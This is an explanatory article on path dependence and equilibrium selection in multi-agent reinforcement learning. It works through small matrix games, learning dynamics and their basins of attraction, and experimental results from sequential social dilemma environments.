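# Path Dependence and Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

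## Games with several equilibria, and agents that learn separately

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents such as warehouse robots or competing pricing programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. The agents are playing a game in the mathematical sense, and many games have more than one stable outcome, or equilibrium. Equilibrium selection is the question of which one the agents reach. Learning is path dependent when, for the same game and learning rule, the final outcome depends on the starting point or on chance events along the way. For example, the same two pricing programs might settle on high prices in one run and low prices in the next.

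A game can have several stable outcomes, some much better than others. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that when AI systems operate among people and programs that adapt to them, the greater risk is that the whole system reaches a bad equilibrium, rather than that it fails to reach one. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, count equilibrium selection as one of two main difficulties for agents that learn separately. The other is that each agent's environment keeps changing as the other agents learn. Stating either difficulty precisely requires some game theory.

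### Games, policies and Nash equilibrium

A game in its simplest form has a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose simultaneously and may randomise, in which case their average payoffs matter. A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's payoff given the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

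Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided players may randomise. More important for this section, he closed the paper by noting that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a given player has the same expected payoff at every equilibrium, but in other games that payoff can differ between equilibria.

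Most learning tasks last longer than one move. A Markov game, or stochastic game, adds a state, meaning everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. In each state, all the agents choose actions at once. Their joint action determines the probabilities of the next state and each agent's reward. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Each agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards over time, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives more weight to later rewards. With a single agent, the Markov game becomes a Markov decision process, the standard model in single-agent reinforcement learning. Many experiments use sequential social dilemmas, which are Markov games where agents cooperate or defect through a course of behaviour instead of a single move.

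### Four small games

Four games with two players and two actions cover most of what follows. In each pair of payoffs the row player's comes first.

| Game (first action, second action) | Both first | Row first, column second | Row second, column first | Both second | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt (Stag, Hare) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 3 | Both Stag; both Hare; one mixed |
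| Prisoner's Dilemma (Cooperate, Defect) | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | Both Defect |
| Chicken (Swerve, Straight) | 6, 6 | 2, 7 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 | One swerves and the other goes straight (two of these); one mixed |
| Matching Pennies (Heads, Tails) | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | One mixed |

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium because a hunter who switches to hares lowers their payoff from 4 to 3. Both hunting hares is also an equilibrium because a hunter who switches to the stag lowers their payoff from 3 to 0. In the mixed equilibrium, each hunts the stag with probability 3/4. Hunting the stag then yields 4 × 3/4 = 3 on average, the same as hunting hares, so neither hunter gains by switching.

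A Prisoner's Dilemma played once has no equilibrium selection problem because defecting is always the best response. It earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Both players therefore end up with 1, when they could each have had 3 by cooperating.

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each would like to go straight while the other swerves. Both outcomes in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves are equilibria. The driver who goes straight gets 7 and the one who swerves gets 2. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of about 4.67. The total payoff is highest when both swerve, but this is not an equilibrium because either driver can raise their own payoff from 6 to 7 by going straight.

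In Matching Pennies, the row player wins if the coins match and the column player wins if they differ. For any fixed pair of choices, the loser would have done better by switching, so the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability. The difficulty is reaching this equilibrium, because an agent that always plays whichever action currently looks best cannot represent an even mixture. Two such agents cycle through the four combinations of heads and tails for as long as training lasts.

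Individual studies use other payoffs. Three of the four games above have the payoffs in Garrido-Merchán's *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning. Its Stag Hunt gives the lone stag hunter 1 instead of 0, which lowers the break-even probability from 3/4 to 2/3. The ranking of the payoffs determines whether a game is a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma, but some results also depend on the thresholds, which change with the exact values.

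### Why repetition adds equilibria

When the same two players play a game repeatedly and remember past rounds, each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. A strategy that depends only on the previous round has five entries, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Weis and colleagues generate practice opponents for their learning agents this way, using probabilities of cooperating as the entries. Four strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma come up often (C stands for cooperate, D for defect).

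| Strategy | First round | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the player itself defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until somebody defects and then always defects. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after 1 or 0. Two players who share any one of these strategies cooperate until one of them makes a mistake. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting from then on. Two grim-trigger players fall into permanent defection. Two win-stay-lose-shift players both defect once and then return to cooperation.

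Cooperation of this sort is an equilibrium only if the agents are patient enough. Against grim trigger, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − γ), while defecting is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when γ is 1/2 or more. Tit-for-tat punishes defection less, so agents must be more patient for it to support cooperation. Garrido-Merchán shows that alternating between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5 every other round, beats steady cooperation against tit-for-tat whenever γ is below 2/3. At γ = 0.6, for example, grim trigger supports cooperation but tit-for-tat does not.

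Win-stay-lose-shift is a borderline case with these payoffs. Defecting once gains 2 immediately and loses 2 one round later, so with any discounting the defection is worthwhile and the strategy is not a best response to itself. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were 3.5 instead of 3, a discount factor of 0.6 would be enough to make it one.

Always defecting remains an equilibrium whatever the discount factor, so repetition only adds equilibrium outcomes. Under the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, almost any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce is the result of some equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the other could hold it to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, so patient enough players can average 3 each in one equilibrium, or 4.3 and 1.01 in another.

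Garrido-Merchán concludes that reporting that learners "reached an equilibrium" of this repeated game is almost uninformative without identifying which one. A reported cooperation rate also reflects settings unrelated to the learning algorithm. For example, agents that cannot see the previous round can sustain only defection. If the same algorithm defects at γ = 0.4 and cooperates at γ = 0.6, the experiment may simply have located the grim-trigger threshold.

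### Two ways to learn

Equilibrium analysis leaves open how anyone gets to an equilibrium. Most of the learning agents in this literature use some version of two rules.

In Q-learning the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect after taking action a in state s. Each time it takes an action, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′, it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

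The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The bracketed term is the gap between what the agent has just experienced and what it had expected, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap each update closes. The agent usually explores by the ε-greedy rule, taking the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε.

Random exploration by one player can change which action the other prefers. In a Stag Hunt, a player that ignores the future (γ = 0), with α = 0.1 and estimates of 3.2 for Stag and 3 for Hare, hunts the stag. If its partner explores and goes for a hare, the player receives 0 and its estimate for Stag falls to 2.88. Hare now has the higher estimate, so the player switches. Afterwards it tries Stag only when it explores, so its estimate for Stag has few chances to recover.

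Policy-gradient methods do without the table. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, often the weights of a neural network, and the agent moves them in the direction that raises its expected return J:

θ ← θ + α ∇J(θ)

The agent does not know J, so it estimates the gradient from play. After taking action a in state s and collecting a return G from there on, it can use

θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a | s; θ)

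where π(a | s; θ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action. Actions with high returns become more likely. Many current systems are actor-critic methods, which combine the two ideas: a learned value estimate judges the actions, and a gradient step adjusts the policy.

In the Stag Hunt, if one player hunts the stag with probability x and the other with probability y, the first player's expected payoff is 4xy + 3(1 − x). The gradient with respect to x is 4y − 3, so the first player shifts towards the stag if its partner hunts the stag more than three quarters of the time, and towards the hare if the partner does so less often. This shift is gradual, whereas the Q-learner switches suddenly.

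### The moving target

The simplest way to train several agents is to give each one its own copy of such a rule. An independent learner updates its policy from its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. This is exactly right if the other agents' policies are fixed, because the Markov game then reduces to a Markov decision process for the remaining agent, and the optimal policy in that process is the best response. Q-learning then has its usual convergence guarantee, provided the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace and the agent tries every action often enough.

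The premise fails when all the agents learn at once. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, illustrate this with Rock-Paper-Scissors. Paper is the best response to a partner that always plays Rock, but the partner is learning too, so the best response changes as the partner's play does. Researchers call this the moving target problem. In the Stag Hunt, the slope 4y − 3 changes sign when y, the partner's probability of hunting stag, crosses 3/4, even though the payoffs stay the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's return can rise or fall even after it stops learning, because others are still updating. Stored experience also becomes outdated, since it records how partners used to behave.

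Independent learners often settle even without the guarantee. But while a single agent in a fixed environment has one best achievable return, several agents adjusting to each other can settle at many different points, with different returns. They may also never settle. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that no dynamics meeting a minimal set of requirements converges to Nash equilibrium in every game. They conclude that Nash equilibrium is an incomplete description of what agents do in the long run.

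### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Before anyone simulated learners, game theorists looked for principles that would select one equilibrium from the payoffs alone. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two, and their terms are still standard. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player at least as much as any other equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is for everyone to hunt the stag, which gives each player 4 instead of the 3 they would get in the other equilibrium.

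Risk dominance accounts for uncertainty about the partner's action. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against a partner who picks each action with probability one half. Against such a partner, hunting stag earns an average of (4 + 0)/2 = 2 and hunting hare earns 3, so the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant and the two criteria disagree. A more general test compares the products of what each player would lose by abandoning the equilibrium alone, which are 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 3 × 3 = 9 for hare. Harsanyi and Selten argued in 1988 that rational players should choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but by 1995 Harsanyi had come to favour risk dominance.

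In Chicken, neither criterion can select between the two unequal equilibria, because they are mirror images and the payoffs give no reason to favour one driver over the other. If two identical learners end up in one of them, the outcome must be due to a difference in starting point or to chance during learning.

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a kind of Stag Hunt when players choose once between grim trigger and always defecting. In average return per round, two grim-trigger players get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. When the two types meet, the grim-trigger player gets γ and the defector gets 5 − 4γ. For γ above 1/2, both matched pairs are strict equilibria, and cooperation is payoff-dominant. But grim trigger does better against an even mixture only if 3 + γ exceeds 6 − 4γ, which requires γ above 0.6. Between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation is stable once established, but defection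 does better against a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy.

Agents can settle on a cautious equilibrium with a lower reward even when their interests don't conflict. Garrido-Merchán works through a game in which two agents, each with three actions, always receive the same reward. If both choose the first, second or third action, the reward is 10, 6 or 4 respectively. If one chooses the first and the other the second, it is −20, and any mismatch involving the third gives 0. A single controller would choose the first action for both agents and receive 10. But while an agent's partner is still exploring at random, the agent's average reward is −3.33 for the first action, −4.67 for the second and 1.33 for the third. Two independent Q-learners that act on those averages settle on the third action and receive 4.

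## How the starting point and the learning rule decide the outcome

The two Q-learners in the three-action game ended up with a reward of 4 because both began by acting at random. If both had begun with a strong preference for the first action, they would have kept choosing it and received 10. Only the starting point differs between the two cases, so the learning is path dependent.

The basin of attraction of an outcome is the set of starting points from which a given learning rule leads to it. In symbols, if φₜ(x) stands for the agents' policies at time t after starting at x, then the basin of an outcome x* contains every x for which φₜ(x) approaches x* as t grows. The boundary between two basins is a separatrix. Two pairs of agents that start close together but on opposite sides of it end up in different places. (Under chaos, which a later section covers, tiny differences matter even far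 from any such boundary.)

### Three reasons why runs differ

Two training runs on the same game can end at different equilibria because the agents started with different policies, or because they started with the same policies but explored differently. The experimenter may also have changed the algorithm, the learning rate or the exploration schedule between runs.

Path dependence refers only to differences in outcome caused by the starting policy or by chance events. Changing the algorithm or its settings changes the basins of attraction, so it can change the outcome even if the starting policies and random numbers stay the same. The distinction matters for prediction because chance remains even after a designer has fixed the algorithm and everything else.

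Many experiments vary only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices of one training run. With neural networks, the seed usually determines both the initial weights and the later exploration. If outcomes differ across seeds, that is evidence of path dependence, but it doesn't show whether the starting policies or later chance events caused the difference. To find out, an experimenter can save one set of initial policies and train from it several times with different exploration noise.

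### The Stag Hunt under gradient ascent

The Stag Hunt is simple enough to work out its basins exactly. Let p and q be the two players' probabilities of hunting the stag. The slope of the first player's payoff is 4q − 3, so if both players follow their own gradients in very small steps, the probabilities change at the rates

p′ = 4q − 3 and q′ = 4p − 3,

except that a probability stops when it reaches 0 or 1. Adding the two equations gives (p + q)′ = 4(p + q − 1.5), so the sum moves away from 1.5 at a growing speed. Subtracting them gives (p − q)′ = −4(p − q), so the players become more alike. The separatrix is therefore the line p + q = 1.5, which runs through the mixed equilibrium at (0.75, 0.75). From above the line both players end up always hunting the stag, and from below it both end up hunting hares.

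Inside the square of possible starting points, the region above the line is a triangle with corners at (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (1, 1). Its area is 1/8, so if the starting probabilities are uniformly random, only 12.5% of pairs reach the stag equilibrium, even though it gives both players a higher reward.

The same calculation works for other payoffs. If each player prefers the stag whenever the partner hunts it with probability above t, and t is at least one half, the separatrix is p + q = 2t and the share of starting points that reach Stag is 2(1 − t)². This share is 50% for t = 0.5, about 22% for t = 2/3 and 2% for t = 0.9.

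These shares depend on uniformly random starts. A newly initialised neural network usually gives its actions roughly equal probabilities, which puts both players near (0.5, 0.5), well inside the hare basin. Nearly all such pairs would end up hunting hares, compared with 87.5% under uniformly random starts.

Chance affects the outcome because real learners have to estimate the slope from play. Suppose each player adjusts its probability of playing Stag by 0.01 times the difference between what Stag and Hare would have earned against the partner's actual move. That difference is +1 if the partner hunted the stag and −3 if the partner hunted a hare, so it averages 4q − 3. Let both players start at 0.76, just inside the stag basin. With probability 0.58, both hunt the stag in the first round and both probabilities rise to 0.77. With probability 0.06, both hunt hares and both probabilities fall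 to 0.73, which puts the pair in the hare basin. Later rounds could still return the pair to the stag basin, but the average movement is now towards Hare.

### A different rule moves the separatrix

Replicator dynamics is a learning rule from evolutionary biology. The probability of an action grows in proportion to that probability and to the amount by which the action's payoff exceeds the player's average payoff. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, show that a smooth version of Q-learning turns into replicator dynamics when the exploration rate is zero. In the Stag Hunt, Stag earns 4q and the first player's average payoff is 4pq + 3(1 − p), so the rule becomes

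p′ = p(1 − p)(4q − 3) and q′ = q(1 − q)(4p − 3).

The signs and the three equilibria are the same as under gradient ascent. The new factor p(1 − p) changes the speeds. It is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when a player almost always chooses the same action.

Gradient ascent and replicator dynamics can lead to different outcomes from the same starting point. Suppose the first player initially hunts the stag with probability p = 0.95 and the second with probability q = 0.5. Under gradient ascent, p initially falls at a rate of 1 while q rises at 0.8. When p reaches 0.75, q has risen only to 0.60, and both probabilities then fall until both players hunt only hares. Under replicator dynamics, p initially falls at a rate of about 0.05 while q rises at 0.2. When q reaches 0.75, p is still about 0.90, and both then rise to 1.

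To find the exact separatrix, divide one equation by the other, collect the terms in p on one side and those in q on the other, and integrate. The result is that

p³(1 − p) / q³(1 − q)

stays constant throughout learning. Any path that leads to the mixed equilibrium must have the same value as the mixed equilibrium itself, which is 1. The separatrix therefore satisfies p³(1 − p) = q³(1 − q). (The diagonal p = q satisfies this too, but it is the path that two identical players follow, so the separatrix is the other solution.) At q = 0.5 it passes through p ≈ 0.92. The starting point (0.95, 0.5) is on the stag side of this curve but on the hare side of the line p + q = 1.5.

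Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, used a conserved quantity of this kind to calculate the basins of a Stag Hunt with a threshold of 2/3. They found that 26.4% of uniformly random starts lead to Stag under replicator dynamics. For gradient ascent in the same game, the formula above gives 22.2%. In the game here, with a threshold of 3/4, the share under replicator dynamics is 3/4 − 3π/16, or 16.1%.

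Even "policy gradient" covers more than one learning rule. In most software the agent adjusts a weight θ instead of the probability p itself, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Following the gradient with respect to θ multiplies the rate of change of p by p(1 − p) twice, which moves the separatrix again.

| Learning rule | Rate of change of p | With q = 0.5, reaches Stag if p is above | Share of uniform starts that reach Stag |
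|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the probability | 4q − 3 | 1 (never) | 12.5% |
| Replicator dynamics | p(1 − p)(4q − 3) | 0.92 | 16.1% |
| Gradient ascent on the weight θ | p²(1 − p)²(4q − 3) | 0.88 | about 20% |

Experimenters can also measure basins directly by training from a grid of starting points. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) used a 21 × 21 grid in their own version of the Stag Hunt. Ordinary policy gradient reached cooperation from 27.0% of the starting points, and a method that accounts for the partner's learning reached it from a larger share.

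### What local convergence leaves open

For policy-gradient methods in general Markov games, the main positive result is local. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, call a Nash equilibrium π* stable if, for every other set of policies π close enough to it,

⟨v(π), π − π*⟩ < 0,

where v(π) collects every agent's gradient of its own return. The condition means that the agents' combined update always points at least partly back towards π*. In the Stag Hunt both pure equilibria meet it. At the mixed equilibrium the expression equals 8(p − 0.75)(q − 0.75), which is positive when both players are on the same side of 0.75, so the mixed equilibrium is not stable.

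Under their theorem, every stable equilibrium has a surrounding region from which policy gradient converges to it with probability at least 1 − δ. The failure probability δ can be made arbitrarily small if the learning steps are small enough and shrink at a suitable rate. This holds even when agents estimate their gradients only from the rewards they receive, as long as their exploration also declines at a suitable rate. The theorem covers agents that store a separate probability for every action in every state. The paper leaves neural-network policies to later work.

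Giannou and colleagues give two reasons why the guarantee can't extend to every starting point. Several equilibria or cycles may each attract nearby learners. Noise can also push agents out of an equilibrium's basin, possibly permanently, however close to the equilibrium they start. In the Stag Hunt, the theorem applies equally to both pure equilibria, so it gives no reason to expect one more than the other. Shcherbinin and colleagues address this gap by studying the probability of entering the desired basin as a separate quantity.

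For larger games, the basins are hard to determine. Hirota (2026), in *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics*, derives a test that uses only the payoffs and the starting point. Replicator dynamics are guaranteed to reach the chosen equilibrium from any starting point that passes. In coordination games where each player has two actions, the test identifies the whole basin. Hirota generated 100 random games of each size from two to six actions per player, picked a pure equilibrium in each as the target, and simulated learning from 2,000 random starting points per game.

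| Actions per player | Starts that reached the target | Starts that passed the basic test | Starts still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.3% | 92.3% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 47.5% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 68.1% | 7.2% | 15.3% |
| 6 | 56.9% | 0.1% | 30.2% |

With six actions, the target still attracted more than half of the starts, but the test could confirm almost none of them in advance. The unresolved runs may have been cycling or converging very slowly. Simulation is then the practical way to find the basin, but the runs must be long because early movement can mislead. In one of Hirota's examples, one player initially chooses the target action 96% of the time and the other only 10% of the time. The first player's probability falls at first, yet both players end up at the target. The start (0.95, 0.5) in the Stag Hunt behaves the same way under replicator dynamics.

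### Games in which learning always settles

In some games, convergence is guaranteed from every starting point. In a potential game, when one player alone changes strategy, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Players who each follow their own gradient therefore all increase the same function, so they can't cycle. Panageas and Piliouras proved that replicator dynamics converges to a single point from any start in several classes of potential game. *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games* (Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues, 2024) extends convergence to a family of rules that includes gradient descent and replicator dynamics.

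But the point where learning settles need not be a good one. The Stag Hunt is itself a potential game, with potential

Φ(p, q) = 4pq − 3p − 3q + 3.

The potential equals 1 when both players hunt the stag, 3 when both hunt hares, and 0 when they hunt different animals. Its slope in p is 4q − 3, as required. The higher of its two peaks is at the equilibrium with the lower payoffs, so even a method that always found the highest point would choose Hare.

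The rules in this section can't favour an equilibrium for being payoff-dominant, because a gradient learner responds only to differences between the payoffs of its own actions. Subtracting 3 from each player's payoff whenever the partner hunts the stag leaves those differences unchanged, so every gradient is the same as before and learning follows the same paths. But two stag hunters now get 1 each, two hare hunters still get 3 each, and players who choose different actions get 0. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is now for both players to hunt hare instead of stag.

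In an identical-interest game, where all agents receive the same reward, the reward is a potential, so its highest peak is the best outcome. Learners can still stop at a lower peak. In the three-action game with rewards of 10, 6 and 4, an agent that switches alone from any of the three matched outcomes gets 0 or −20, so all three are stable. To move from 4 to 10, both agents would have to switch at the same time.

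The loss from bad equilibria depends on how often learners reach them. The usual measure, the price of anarchy, compares the best possible outcome with the worst equilibrium, and Sakos and colleagues point out that it ignores the learning process. Panageas and Piliouras instead weight each equilibrium by the size of its basin. They consider games in which two players both receive 1 for matching on one action, w for matching on the other, and nothing for a mismatch. Because w can be arbitrarily large, the worst pure equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad compared with the best. But for uniformly random starts under replicator dynamics, the best outcome is never more than about 1.21 times the average one, because raising w also enlarges the better equilibrium's basin. In the Stag Hunt, a higher payoff at the better equilibrium need not enlarge its basin. If the payoff for hunting the stag together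 and the payoff for hunting hares beside a stag hunter rise by the same amount, the stag basin stays just as small.

### Zero-sum games

In two-player zero-sum games, equilibria can prescribe different behaviour even though they all give a player the same expected payoff. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) compared standard solution methods on six small games whose full sets of equilibria are known. One was Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which the first player can bluff at a range of rates in equilibrium.

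In Leal's study, R-NaD, which pulls each policy towards a reference policy and updates the reference as it goes, reached a bluffing rate of 0.180 in Kuhn poker. CFR+, which uses an average of the policies it has tried, reached 0.068. Leal also generated 180 random games. In the 162 where both methods converged, R-NaD always reached the equilibrium with the most evenly randomised play, while CFR+ reached a less random one 94% of the time. Leal tested in one game whether more computation would close the gap, and it did not. The learning rule causes these differences, not path dependence. Leal stresses that the seed makes no difference, but this is guaranteed because the methods in the study use exact calculations with no random sampling. That finding doesn't carry over to agents that learn from random experience.

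Leal found path dependence when the starting policy varied. With R-NaD in Kuhn poker, varying the initial tendency to bet led to bluffing rates from 0.08 to 0.18, all at exact equilibria. Against opponents who folded or called too often, the choice between the R-NaD and CFR+ equilibria made little practical difference, changing the expected payoff by less than 0.02.

With more than two players, a zero-sum game can have equilibria with different payoffs. Leonardos and colleagues studied networks of agents in which each plays against its neighbours and all payoffs sum to zero. In a seven-agent example without exploration, some agents ended with a different strategy in each of 100 runs. When only three agents explored, the outcome still varied. When all seven explored at a constant positive rate, they reached the same outcome from every starting point that gave each action some probability,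 and Leonardos and colleagues proved that this holds for all games of this class.

In the Stag Hunt, path dependence can persist even when every player explores. Under the same smooth Q-learning rule, learning settles where p = 1/(1 + e^(−(4q − 3)/T)) and the same equation holds with p and q swapped, where T is the exploration rate. At T = 0.1 there are still two stable outcomes, one close to each pure equilibrium, and the starting point determines which one the players reach. At T = 0.5 the stag outcome no longer exists, and the players eventually hunt hares almost all the time wherever they start.

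## Evidence from sequential social dilemmas

Hunting the stag is a single action in the previous section's Stag Hunt, but in a richer environment agents have to learn how to find each other and trap the animal while also learning whether hunting it is worthwhile. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) proposed a formal definition of sequential social dilemmas that classifies whole policies as cooperating or defecting.

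### Payoffs between trained policies

To apply their definition, a researcher chooses a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and sets two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperating and those above the upper one as defecting. Policies in between count as neither. The researcher then plays trained policies against each other and records four average returns:

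- R, for each of two cooperators;
- P, for each of two defectors;
- S, for a cooperator facing a defector;
- T, for a defector facing a cooperator.

The Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if greed, fear or both are present. Greed means T > R, so an agent does better by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating with one. Fear means P > S, so an agent does worse by cooperating with a defector than by defecting too. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear, Chicken has only greed, and the Stag Hunt has only fear. When there is fear without greed, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria of the four-payoff table, which creates an equilibrium selection problem.

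The table presents the two policies as ready-made options. It doesn't show how hard each one is to learn, and therefore which one an untrained network is likely to find.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of independent learners in two grid games. Each agent used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the Q-value of each action.

In Gathering, two players earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect, and apples reappear after a delay. A player can also fire a beam, and a rival hit twice is removed from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward directly, so its only benefit is having the apples to oneself. Agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or when removal lasted a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful. Most of the resulting dilemmas had Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs.

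In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, with extra reward if both are there. The wolves made more joint captures when the extra reward or the radius was larger. Some wolves met first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. Depending on the settings, the payoff table was that of a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt game.

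The outcome also depended on the agents. Those that gave more weight to later rewards defected more in both games. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the skills, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. Both games can have Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, so one could not have predicted the difference from the payoff table.

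These comparisons do not demonstrate path dependence, because each changes either the game or the learning algorithm. Leibo and colleagues report average behaviour for each setting and do not give the number of seeds. The two styles of joint hunting may be alternative conventions, but Leibo and colleagues do not report whether pairs trained under identical settings adopted different styles.

### Harvest and Clean Up

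Two later environments became standard tests. In Harvest, agents collect apples that regrow only if other apples remain nearby. In Clean Up, apples grow in an orchard only if agents keep a river clean, which earns them no reward and takes them away from the apples. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) classifies Harvest as a commons dilemma, where individuals overuse a shared resource, and Clean Up as a public goods dilemma, where individuals must give something up to provide one.

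In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained groups of independent deep Q-learners in an early version of Harvest. At first the agents moved almost at random and left enough apples for regrowth. From about episode 900 they were skilled enough to strip the map, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as at the start. The harvest recovered after about episode 1,500, because agents learned to hit each other with a beam that removes its target for 25 steps. This left fewer agents harvesting at any moment, so the apples lasted. The total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level.

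An experimenter who stopped at episode 1,500 would have reported a collapse, although the agents were still learning. A poor result at the end of training may therefore not be an equilibrium.

The same paper has some evidence that which agents benefit is path dependent. Perolat and colleagues trained twelve agents with identical abilities on maps divided into four regions. Where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the harvest. As with the identical drivers in Chicken, only starting weights or chance could determine which agent learned this first.

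Some agent will always be ahead early on, if only by luck. To test whether such a lead lasts, Perolat and colleagues picked the most successful agent of the first 1,000 episodes and followed its later rewards. Its advantage faded on the map with four equally rich regions. On a map with one richer region, the other agents never caught up. With more entrances or no walls, there was no lasting advantage.

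If a different agent held a lasting lead in each run, averaging each agent's reward across runs could make all twelve agents look equal. Perolat and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring equality within each run, but they don't state how many runs they made.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) provide more recent baselines in *SocialJax*, a set of nine social dilemmas that run on graphics processors. A billion steps of the simplest game take under three hours, compared with 150 hours or more in older software, so training many seeds now takes much less time. They trained agents on either individual rewards or the group's total reward, mainly using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

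| Environment | Mean return, own reward | Mean return, shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coins (taking the other player's coins harms them) | 39 ± 5 | 164 ± 0 |
| Harvest, open map | 67 ± 0 | 420 ± 35 |
| Clean Up | 0 ± 0 | 970 ± 90 |
| Coop Mining (iron alone, or more valuable gold together) | 446 ± 49 | 726 ± 9 |

Sharing rewards changes the game, so the gap between the columns is not path dependence either. But Guo and colleagues mixed the two kinds of trained agent in the original games. In Coins and Harvest, an agent earned more by cooperating if all the others cooperated, and more by defecting if some of them defected. Restraint by everyone and overharvesting by everyone are therefore both stable when agents choose between these two policies. Agents that learned from scratch on their own rewards still ended up overharvesting. In Clean Up, apples grow only if at least three agents clean,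 so a lone cleaner in a group of defectors gains nothing.

If there was more than one run, the spread of zero for Harvest and Clean Up means that all runs reached the same outcome. Guo and colleagues refer to variation across seeds but don't say how many they used, and their printed settings for Clean Up list only one. In their main training curves, all agents share one network and so can't differ in starting weights, but separate networks gave nearly identical curves. The results suggest that the usual random initialisation lies well inside the basin of the bad outcome, but they don't show where other starting policies would lead.

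### A Stag Hunt from two starting points

A direct test of path dependence keeps the game and the algorithm fixed and changes the starting policies. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) does this with a Stag Hunt on a 5 × 5 grid. Two agents each earn 25 for catching the stag together and 2 for reaching a plant, and an agent that meets the stag alone loses 1. Eight versions of the game differ in whether the agents and the stag start in fixed or random places, and in whether the stag approaches the nearest agent or moves at random.

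Yasir and colleagues trained independent PPO agents five times in each version. In five versions the agents learned to hunt much of the time. In the other three, all with a randomly moving stag, they settled on plants. Training for twelve times as long with other settings made no difference.

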